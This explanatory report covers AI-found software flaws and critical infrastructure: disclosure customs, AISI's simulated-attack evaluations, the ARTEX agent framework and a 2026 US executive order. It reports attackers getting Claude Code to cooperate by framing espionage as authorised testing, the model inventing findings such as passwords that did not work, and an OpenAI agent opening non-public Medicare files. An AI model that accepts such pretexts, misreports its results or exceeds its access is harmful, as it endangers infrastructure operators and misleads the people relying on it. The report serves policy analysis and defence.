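# Frontier AI as a Critical-Infrastructure Security Problem: Government Strategies and Clearinghouses for AI-Found Software Flaws

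## Critical infrastructure and how software flaws were disclosed before AI

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's safety, health or economy, such as power, water, pipelines, hospitals and banking. All of them now depend on software, which contains flaws that attackers can use. For more than three decades, the disclosure of such flaws followed a loose set of customs. The finder told the people who could fix the flaw, kept quiet for an agreed time, and then published it. By 2026, AI models were finding flaws faster than people could fix them, and governments had started to treat that as a danger to infrastructure. The United States responded with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to collect reports of flaws from many finders and pass them to those who must act. Gold Eagle builds on the older customs and agencies, so this section describes those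 first.

### Who runs it and who watches over it

Congress wrote the usual American definition of critical infrastructure shortly after the attacks of September 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), it covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that losing them would cripple security, the economy or public health. The government has had trouble applying this broad definition. The Department of Homeland Security's first national list of critical assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. A stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, but officials and operators (the companies and public bodies that run infrastructure) told congressional auditors that it was of little use. Anyone who wants to warn every critical operator about a software flaw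 therefore lacks a good list of them.

Federal policy sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with a lead agency called a sector risk management agency. The Environmental Protection Agency is responsible for water, the Department of Energy for electricity, oil and gas, the Department of Health and Human Services for hospitals, and the Treasury for banks. Pipelines belong to two sectors, energy and transport. The national coordinator is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 inside the Department of Homeland Security.

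These agencies mostly ask and advise. CISA has described its infrastructure work as largely voluntary, done with the companies and other public bodies that own or operate most of the country's infrastructure. Roughly speaking, most of that infrastructure is private, although many water plants belong to towns. CISA can issue binding directives about software flaws only to federal agencies. It offers everyone else free scanning and advice. Since 2021 it has also been able to subpoena an internet provider to learn who owns an exposed machine, so that it can warn the owner. CISA then leaves it to the owner to decide whether to fix the machine. Some sectors have a regulator with stronger powers. The Transportation Security Administration imposed binding rules on pipeline companies after a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted East Coast gasoline supplies for nearly a week in 2021.

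Industry has its own channels, the information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). An ISAC circulates warnings among the members of one sector, runs an operations center and holds exercises. Their national council listed 24 of them in July 2025. Their strength varies. The one for food and agriculture closed in 2008 because too few companies used it, and came back under its own name only in 2023. In March 2025, the one that serves state and local governments lost federal money worth half its remaining budget for the year. That same month, the Department of Homeland Security ended the legal framework under which companies and agencies could confer in confidence. CISA had a successor in place by July 2026, after a gap of more than a year (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

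### One flaw, two kinds of computer

In a hypothetical case, a volunteer maintains a small open-source library, which is ready-made code that other programmers build into their products. The library unpacks messages that arrive over a network but doesn't check their length. A message that is too long spills into memory outside the space reserved for it, and a carefully built one can make the computer run the sender's commands.

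That mistake is a vulnerability, or flaw. A working message that takes advantage of it is an exploit. The volunteer, called the maintainer, can remove the flaw by adding a length check, and that change to the code is a patch. Someone who cannot install the patch yet could use a firewall rule to block overlong messages. This is a mitigation, which makes the flaw harder for an attacker to reach but doesn't remove it.

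A water utility might run the library in both the billing program on its office computers and the controller that starts the pumps and sets the chlorine dose. The controller is operational technology, the general name for computers that run physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and valves. An attacker who takes over the billing program can steal customer records or stop the bills going out, while one who takes over the controller can change the water supplied to customers.

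Controllers are also harder to repair than office computers. An office computer can restart overnight, but restarting a controller may mean stopping the pumps, and a careful operator waits until the manufacturer has tested the new version. In May 2026, CISA began urging operators to prepare to disconnect their operational technology from business systems, telecommunications networks and outside suppliers during a crisis (Collins, 2026, *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). Operators need such a plan because equipment such as pumps is normally connected to business systems such as billing.

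### From private report to installed fix

The customary way of handling such a flaw is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures since it opened in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*, which is about as close as there is to a standard account of the process.

A finder, often an independent researcher or a security company, discovers a flaw and describes it in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. The finder sends the report privately to the software's maintainer or, for a commercial product, to the vendor. The recipient checks whether the flaw is real, whether anyone has already reported it, and how urgent it is compared with other pending work. The two parties agree on an embargo, a period during which neither tells the public about the flaw. The recipient then writes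 and tests a patch. When the patch is ready or the embargo ends, the parties publish a notice with a public identifier for the flaw, and the people who run the software install the patch.

Flaws are kept secret at first because a public warning that offers users no remedy helps attackers until a remedy arrives. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* lists deployment as the final phase of disclosure, but it treats the operator's work after publication as a separate discipline, vulnerability management. Disclosure customs are detailed up to the day of publication but sparse afterward, when a water plant faces most of the difficulty.

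A flaw in a shared library takes more steps to fix. Once the maintainer has a patch, the billing vendor and the controller vendor must each build it into their own product, test the result and ship it. Each extra step between the person who fixes the code and the person who owns the machine makes a timely fix less likely, according to CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD*, and some machines never get one. Willis (2025), of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, calls the delay between the library's fix and the fix in products that use it the "upstream patch gap". The gap is itself a danger when the code is open source, because anyone can read the patch. Google Project Zero (2019) regards a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to publishing the flaw. On that view, the water plant is more exposed from the day the maintainer publishes the patch until the controller vendor ships its own fix.

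A finder can bring a case to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, whose staff check the report and decide whether to take it on. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time. If they accept, they contact the vendor, set a publication date, look for downstream vendors whose products contain the faulty code, and try to get them the patch privately before publication. They show the vendor and the finder a draft of the notice a week or two before it is published. If the original vendor never answers, CERT/CC warns the downstream vendors as best it can and publishes anyway.

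One reason to coordinate disclosure through a central hub is that it requires fewer lines of communication than leaving vendors to coordinate among themselves. CERT/CC points out that N parties who all talk to one another need N(N − 1)/2 separate lines, so twenty vendors need 190. If each vendor talks only to a hub, they need twenty. But a hub doesn't reduce the number of people who know about the flaw, and CERT/CC warns that the chance of a leak grows dramatically with every added party. It advises considering a shorter embargo for bigger cases, but these also take longer to fix, and nobody has found a way to resolve this conflict.

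Organizations also differ on whether to tell operators about a flaw before it is made public. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows early notice to critical-infrastructure sites if its staff believe those sites are at risk. Project Zero refuses requests for early notice by default, even from affected organizations, because in its experience early sharing led to leaks, slower patches and arbitrary choices about who was told. The water utility in the example would probably prefer CERT/CC's policy, because it could then block the overlong messages weeks before the patch came.

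### The public lists

The public identifier is a CVE number, from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. CISA pays for the list and the nonprofit MITRE Corporation runs it. Many large vendors are allowed to assign numbers to flaws in their own products. CERT/CC assigns them in the cases it coordinates when no vendor can or will. The record then goes to the public list and to the National Vulnerability Database, a federal catalogue that has traditionally added severity scores.

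When a software flaw has a single CVE number, the maintainer of the affected library, the vendor of a controller that uses it and the engineer at a water plant can all tell that they are discussing the same flaw, provided the engineer knows that the library is inside the controller. In 2014, more than one party independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in a very widely used encryption library, and it ended up with two CVE numbers, one of which the list's managers later withdrew. Much of the world's patching depends on the CVE list. According to press accounts cited by the Congressional Research Service, the list nearly lost its funding in April 2025, before protests from industry and government partners led to a renewed contract.

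A CVE number identifies a known flaw but doesn't indicate whether attackers are using it. Since November 2021, CISA has kept a much shorter list of flaws that have been exploited, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. A flaw qualifies if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy, such as a patch. CISA launched the catalogue together with a directive that requires federal civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates. The directive doesn't bind private water companies, though CISA encourages everyone to fix the listed flaws first. This is a sensible way to set priorities when there are too many flaws to fix at once, but a flaw can be listed only after attackers have used it against someone.

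### Forty-five days and ninety days

Without a deadline for ending an embargo, a vendor can delay a fix indefinitely. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October of that year it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases. The rule still stands. CERT/CC publishes sooner if a flaw is being actively exploited, and later if the flaw requires a change to a technical standard. It argues against waiting until a fix exists because researchers who see no responsible disclosure tend to publish on their own to pressure the vendor, often with a working exploit. It also argues against a shorter deadline, saying that 45 days is already tough for a large organization and that less time would not realistically help.

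The other well-known deadline was Project Zero's 90 days. Until November 2026, the team gave a vendor 90 days to ship a patch. If the vendor met the deadline, the team withheld the technical details for 30 days after the patch so that users could install it. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a flaw patched on day 47, whose details were published on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, the team published the details then, unless the vendor could promise a patch within two more weeks.

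There is decent evidence that deadlines make vendors fix flaws faster. For more than a decade, Project Zero's researchers had reported flaws without a deadline, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. Of the 2,131 flaws handled under the deadline by July 2025, the team published only 95 before a patch was available, a success rate of 95.5%. These are Google's own figures, though, and they slightly overstate how well the system works. Project Zero concedes that some vendors fix the flaws it reports first, at the expense of reports that carry no deadline. The figures also don't measure how many users installed the patches.

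Before 2026, Project Zero argued that publishing an unfixed flaw did little to help criminals. It reasoned that turning one of its reports into a reliable attack took substantial further work, and that anyone with the skill to do that work could find flaws of their own. The argument was reasonable, but it depended on that skill being rare.

Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime. CERT/CC calls documented cases of independent discovery relatively rare. Project Zero was less sure, and gave the overlap between the flaws it found and those attackers found as one reason for having deadlines. But both worked at a time when finding a serious flaw took an expert a good deal of effort, even a team as strong as Project Zero might find a few a year in a given product, and a maintainer could read each report.

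On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. Its deadline falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, whether or not a fix exists. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team now finds several flaws a week, up from a few a year, and thinks the parts of its policy that require negotiation with vendors are fast becoming unmanageable. The AI developer Anthropic, which searches open-source software with its own models, announced deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. In a post quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, the company wrote that the older policies "assumed that fixes moved at human speed" and also assumed that someone else was unlikely to find the same flaw. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen,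 had reached much the same view by May. Federal News Network's *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying of the coming load of discoveries that "we're just not going to be able to keep up using traditional mechanisms".

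## What frontier AI changes in the threat to power, pipelines and hospitals

A flood of flaw reports overloads the people who handle them, but it endangers a power station or a hospital only if four other things are true. Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, must find flaws in bulk. They must be able to join many small steps into a whole intrusion, because one flaw rarely gets an attacker from the internet to a turbine. People who could not have managed such an attack before must gain the ability to do so. And infrastructure operators must be more exposed than other targets. The evidence for these claims varies a lot in quality, so someone can accept that models are good at finding flaws and still doubt that a water plant is in more danger than it was five years ago.

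### Finding the flaws

The claim about finding flaws has the best support, including Project Zero's move from a few flaws a year to several a week and the results of controlled tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has tracked their cyber skills since 2023. In one kind of exercise, a model must find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI grades some of these exercises as expert tasks, which a person would typically need ten or more years of experience to do. No model could complete one before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

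A 70-task version of the suite contains only eight expert-level tasks. The exercises are also easier than real software in one respect, because there is always something to find.

It is harder to tell how much attackers have gained from this. The Bulgarian news site Fakti, in *Chinese Hackers Suspected of Breaches at CIA and FBI*, reports at second hand that attacks on previously unknown flaws rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026. The rise is consistent with attackers using models to find flaws, but a single month makes a poor comparison with a yearly average, the figures don't show that a model found any of the flaws, and defenders may have become better at noticing attacks.

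### A simulated attack in 32 steps

An intruder with one working exploit still has to carry out most of the attack. To test whether a model can do this, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model works alone, with a limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

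Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In April 2026 it completed 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. In May, AISI published results for a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. AISI highlighted the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, because a government that tests a model only at its release could miss such a jump.

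A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant to power and pipelines because it involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The April version of Mythos Preview failed, but it got stuck in the office-computer part and never properly reached the industrial part, so the result reveals little about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer checkpoint completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

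Neither simulated network had security staff or defensive software, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. It also gave the model initial access to the network, so the tests did not measure whether the model could break in. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access, but that nobody could say for sure how it would fare against well-defended ones.

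The undefended simulation is a poor model of a large bank, which has a security team watching its network around the clock. But people are worried about places like a town's water plant, where one person may look after the computers along with much else, and the simulation is probably a fair likeness of that plant's office network. A success rate of three in ten is not very reassuring, because a run of the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an attacker who fails can try again, at least where nobody notices the failure.

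AISI has also tried to measure how fast the skill is growing. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a set of narrower exercises, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

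AISI can't really tell by how much, because the two models reached the limit of what its tasks can measure. Only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a tight limit on tokens. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and it does not claim to know whether the two models mark a faster trend or a one-off. The results date from the spring, and developers have released newer models since.

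The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, disputes that there was any sudden jump. Its paper *The AI Security Landscape* cites researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within a year, which was about right. But this evidence is about programming in general, and it comes from a test where no score can pass 100%. AISI's results bear more directly on attacks. The dispute also matters less than it seems to, because even a steady trend that doubles every five months is far faster than utilities replace their controllers.

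Outside the laboratory, the best-known example of a model running most of an intrusion came in September 2025. Anthropic detected a group, which it described as sponsored by the Chinese state, using its programming product Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as authorised security testing. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) reports the company as saying that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work while people kept strategic control. Anthropic also admitted that the model often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. Because the percentage measures only how much of the activity the model carried out, people may still have done the difficult part.

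### ARTEX

Anthropic's case involved a well-resourced group and a leading commercial model. The main evidence for the separate fear about weaker attackers is a program called ARTEX.

A user named Autumn-27 put ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. The program was meant for penetration testing, in which a company invites someone to break into its systems to find the weak points. ARTEX directs several AI agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools) and automates most of an intrusion, from surveying the target to stealing data. By August, attackers were using it. The author took it down on 8 October and denied any part in the attacks, but copies and a paid version still circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though nobody knows how many belong to criminals.

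On 13 November, the FBI issued a notice about the abuse of ARTEX, an AI-driven framework for penetration testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the bureau found that in some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. It listed energy and healthcare among the sectors under attack, and said that ARTEX was particularly good at finding systems that owners neglect, such as supplier portals and old services.

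ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to outside ones. Some attackers used Claude or GPT, but Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' machines that the FBI examined, above all DeepSeek's small "Flash" models. The FBI attributed this to their adequate skill, low price and lack of visible safeguards when the user called the work penetration testing. The attacks did not require a model like Mythos Preview.

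The attacks have done real damage, though some accounts exaggerate it. In October, attackers went through ConnectWise, whose backup service many businesses use, and tried to get into the accounts of more than 2,250 downstream customers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they got into all of them, but the FBI's phrase, quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), was "attempted authentication". iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers. It also reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX with Claude Code against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people, and that an espionage group the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda targeted more than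 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine.

These cases provide good evidence that ARTEX lets a small group do much more, but weaker evidence that it lets unskilled people do what only experts could do before. The FBI wrote that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets. But Microsoft attributes the ConnectWise attack to a China-aligned group, and Vapor Panda is an espionage group, so both probably had skilled people already. A South Korean gang is a better example. Police there arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records, most of it done with ARTEX. Seven people would have struggled to attack that many organisations by hand, but it is unclear from the reports whether they could have broken into any one of them without help.

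Little public information is available about attacks on infrastructure. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that the FBI did not name any hospital or government department as definitely breached with ARTEX. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA said on 30 November that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations, but it gave no count or names. Infrastructure operators are therefore among the victims, but outsiders cannot tell whether any lost more than data.

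In November, hackers breached US government agencies, including the Treasury. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* describes intrusions into a CIA system for analysing public information and an FBI database of warrants and background checks, as well as an outage at the Department of Agriculture that hit services used to pay farmers. On 4 December the *New York Times* reported that US officials suspected hackers linked to China and that the attacks had involved ARTEX. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says that CISA declined to comment and that the White House and the FBI did not immediately respond.

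So far, officials only suspect this. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that the FBI's notice had not connected ARTEX to those breaches, that the Chinese embassy denies any Chinese role, and that investigators have not established whether the hackers took anything particularly sensitive. An official told the Associated Press that the CIA breach involved no classified information. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* notes that it is also unclear whether this was a planned campaign or the opportunistic probing that Chinese services have done for years. However, officials and experts quoted by the *Times* found so many successes at once unusual.

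An AI agent may break into a system without a human attacker behind it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent did so when it opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Reading files is far less dangerous than stopping a ventilator. But prosecution, sanctions and the threat of retaliation work by discouraging people from choosing to attack, so they do not deter an agent that gets in without anyone intending an attack.

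### How long defenders keep a lead

Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor who uses their models, refuse requests and ban accounts. None of this is possible with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. If the best models are closed, defenders who have access to them get some time to find and fix flaws before attackers can run an equally capable model without supervision.

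In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that lead at 4 to 7 months. AISI gave open and closed models the same tests and looked for the closed model whose results matched the open model's. The range comes from GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. On the narrow exercises, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and on the longer simulated attacks, about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

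The open models were also cheaper. The long simulation cost $85 to run with the Claude models, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. Safeguards hardly hindered the testing. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI's testers asked again.

Mythos Preview came out on 7 April 2026. If the lag held, an open model of similar skill would have appeared between early August and early November, and defenders would have used up their lead over it by December. But AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps, and it considers the comparison on long attacks weaker evidence because it has few simulations. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

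The estimate probably overstates the defenders' advantage in other ways too. It assumes that safeguards keep attackers from using closed models in the meantime, but attackers used Claude Code in the 2025 espionage campaign and again against the South Korean banks. Defenders also benefit from a lead only if they can use it. A small utility that lacks access to the best models, or staff to run them, depends on others to find its flaws, and installing the fixes can then take months.

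The lead of four to seven months applies only to attacks that need a frontier model's skill. A cheap model can already try known vulnerabilities that the owner has not patched, which is what ARTEX typically does, according to the *New York Times* account in the Hindustan Times. An operator with unpatched machines facing the internet is exposed to these attacks now.

### Getting from the office to the machinery

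Breaking into an electricity company's e-mail doesn't by itself cut off power. Three well-documented attacks from before frontier AI show very different ways an intrusion can lead to physical harm.

In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three electricity distributors in western Ukraine. They had spent months inside the companies' office networks, finding a way into the control systems and learning how staff operated them. They then opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. The attack required patience and detailed knowledge of those particular companies, but crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

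The criminals behind the Colonial Pipeline attack did not need anything like this. Their ransomware locked business computers, and investigators found no sign that it had reached the pipeline's controllers. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution.

In May 2017, self-spreading ransomware called WannaCry disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, although the attackers had not chosen hospitals as a target. An estimated 19,000 appointments were cancelled, and several emergency departments turned ambulances away. The disruption occurred because staff could not get at records, test results and some of their scanners, not because anyone had tampered with a medical device to hurt a patient. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw WannaCry exploited about two months earlier.

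Causing a blackout took real knowledge of the machinery, while the pipeline and the hospitals stopped working because ordinary computers failed. Models have so far shown most of their skill on ordinary computers. On that evidence, frontier AI raises the risk to hospitals and pipelines sooner than the risk of a blackout. "Cooling Tower" suggests this difference may not last, but its seven simulated steps are much simpler than a real plant, which has its own odd wiring, mechanical safety devices and staff who can take over by hand.

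Some attackers have reached industrial equipment with very little skill. In December 2025, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies warned about pro-Russian activist groups that had got into controls at sites ranging from water treatment plants to oil wells, according to HSToday's *Joint Advisory Flags Pro-Russia Hacktivist Threats to Critical Infrastructure*. The groups chose easy targets, usually remote connections exposed to the internet with minimal protection, and exaggerated or invented some of their successes. In 2023 and 2024, the Iranian military unit Shahid Kaveh broke into Israeli-made controllers in water, manufacturing and transport systems in several US states, according to The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026). It left a political message on the devices but disrupted very little.

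The physical effects were much worse in October 2026, when attackers raised the temperature in commercial fridges and freezers across France overnight. The French authorities blamed the same Iranian unit and counted 700 targeted sites and at least 15 fires, in a report described in The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. Most of the sites were supermarkets, but France's cybersecurity agency said the hackers had also targeted several small hydroelectric plants, with "moderate effects", and in a later attack staff at a blood bank had to rush to save their stocks, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026). Iran rejects the accusation.

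The company behind many of the ruined fridges said that several were obsolete or ran outdated software. Experts thought the attack looked easy. Nobody has shown that the attackers used AI.

These cases show that many operators are exposed, but not that they are more exposed than, say, law firms or shops, because none of them includes that comparison. Operators do differ from such businesses in how hard their controllers are to repair and in the consequences when something goes wrong.

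In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, explains why exposure that was once tolerable may no longer be. He argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Agents are cheap enough to examine every target closely, including its forgotten websites and home-made applications. A small utility with odd old software was never secure, but it was seldom worth a week of a skilled attacker's time. If Roth is right, many small operators are losing their main protection.

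### The case for doubt

CISA's own alert gives sceptics reason to question whether frontier AI changes the threat to critical infrastructure. Tools like ARTEX add speed and scale, but the agency wrote that they do not change the methods attackers use "or the vulnerabilities they target". Its advice was therefore what security experts have recommended for years: take systems off the internet, patch the riskiest flaws, require stronger logins, divide up networks and rehearse for a breach.

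The record of physical sabotage also supports the sceptics. The most destructive attack described here, on the French fridges, seems to have relied more on obsolete equipment than on clever software. No ARTEX campaign made public so far has stopped a turbine or a pump. Most attempts also fail. Vapor Panda got into roughly one in twenty of its targets, by the minimum figures, and the ConnectWise attackers got into about 7% of theirs. Amazon watched agents at work on decoy systems and believed, with moderate confidence, that they were ARTEX agents. It could not verify the successes they reported elsewhere. Claude often made things up in 2025, so some of those successes may not have happened.

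Current tools also give up stealth for speed, and Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects them to trigger decoys and tripwires, which defenders can set up cheaply. Defenders can use frontier models too. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's engineers used them to look for configuration mistakes in their own cloud platform.

A sceptic would conclude that a government with a limited budget should replace old controllers and take the rest off the internet before it builds anything to handle AI-found flaws. On the evidence of 2026, the sceptic is right about where most of the danger to operators lies.

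It is less convincing as a reason to relax. If Roth's account is correct, small operators lacked protection against speed and scale. An attacker who succeeds only one time in twenty could still breach many utilities by trying every one in a country, at a few dollars each. Noise helps only a defender who can respond in time, and as Roth says, "the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour". At a water plant it may take longer. Later tools may also be less noisy than ARTEX.

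The sceptic's point about old flaws is also limited, because CISA was describing attackers who, by the FBI's account, mostly ran cheap models. AISI's results for Mythos Preview suggest that better models can find and exploit uncatalogued flaws, then move through a weakly defended network on their own. Replacing old controllers would not protect an operator whose new ones contain such a flaw. Someone has to find the flaw before attackers do, tell the manufacturer and get a fix to the plant.

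## What governments have ordered and proposed

In 2026 governments began to decide who should do that work, and with what powers. Their orders and proposals are hard to compare because people use the phrase "AI and critical infrastructure" for three different problems. Attackers may use AI against infrastructure. Operators may install AI inside infrastructure, where it can fail. And the AI industry, with its models, chips and data centers, may itself have become infrastructure.

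A water utility would need different help with each problem. To defend against attackers who use AI, it needs early warnings, patches and a way to run the pumps offline, even if it has never bought any AI itself. If it lets a model set the chlorine dose, patches won't prevent a wrong dose, so it needs hard limits on the dose, tests before installation and someone on site who can take over. If that model runs in a distant data center, the utility also needs somebody to protect the data center and a plan for when the service stops.

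Researchers and officials made some of these distinctions before 2026. In 2024, CSET, a security research center at Georgetown University, distinguished failures of AI systems inside infrastructure from malicious use of AI against it. Homeland Security's guidelines that year, described in PYMNTS's *US Issues Stark Warning on AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, added attacks on the AI systems themselves. The proposal to treat the whole AI industry as infrastructure goes much further than either.

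### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the main American measure on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mostly with AI as a weapon. It set a deadline of 2 July for most of the defensive work and 1 August for a hiring program and all work on testing new models.

The order's first provisions concern the government's own computers. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for intelligence and military systems, had until 2 July to "prioritize" the defense of those systems, and the Secretary of War had the same deadline for his department's systems. A missed deadline would be hard to recognize, because the order sets no measure of success and outsiders can see little of the systems.

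The provision for civilian agencies is more concrete. It gave CISA the same 30 days to issue binding directives, and in June CISA issued one on patching flaws in order of risk, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov.

Another clause gave CISA the same deadline to "facilitate access" to security tools and services for state and local authorities and for operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". The tools could include the most capable AI models where appropriate. The aim is a good one, because these operators are the least able to buy such tools or hire people to use them.

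The order provides no money for it, though. Agencies must use what Congress has already given them, and in July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found it unclear how they would pay for the expanded tools and services. The White House budget office had until 2 July to look for spare money in existing grant programs, but only for applicants who develop AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities, which excludes a rural hospital that only wants to use one.

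CISA also has fewer people to help. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, says the agency has shrunk from nearly 3,400 staff to roughly 2,200, according to Newsroom America. Access to a better tool for finding flaws mainly gives a small utility a longer list of flaws, and someone still has to install the fixes.

One of the remaining provisions created the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. Another gave the government's personnel office until 1 August to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through a program called the US Tech Force. A third, with no deadline, required the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That can help against a gang like the one South Korean police arrested, but it offers little against a foreign intelligence service.

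### Which models count

The rest of the order concerns new models. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview eight weeks before the signing, and officials wanted to see the next such model before attackers did. The order therefore created a category called "covered frontier model" for models whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA until 1 August to develop classified tests and settle the threshold. The NSA's director decides whether a given model passes the threshold, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of CISA. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, and it probably knows as much about breaking into computers as anyone.

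The government has decent reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a published list of tasks could point attackers toward the skills the government fears most. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible. Developers have to ask the government whether a model crosses it, and agencies share the results "as appropriate". By contrast, Britain's AISI publishes much of what it learns, so a British hospital's security staff can read how Mythos Preview performed and judge for themselves.

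In May, before the order, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar agreements dating from 2024. The center had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) therefore overstates the change when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment.

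The order introduces a formal threshold and moves the decision from a civilian testing center to an intelligence agency. The Commerce Department keeps only a consulting role.

### Thirty days, and then the partners

Once a model counts as covered, its developer may give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Access would therefore widen in three stages, first to the government, then to a chosen group of companies and other organizations, and then to everyone else. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Trump had walked away from a draft in May that gave the government 90 days.

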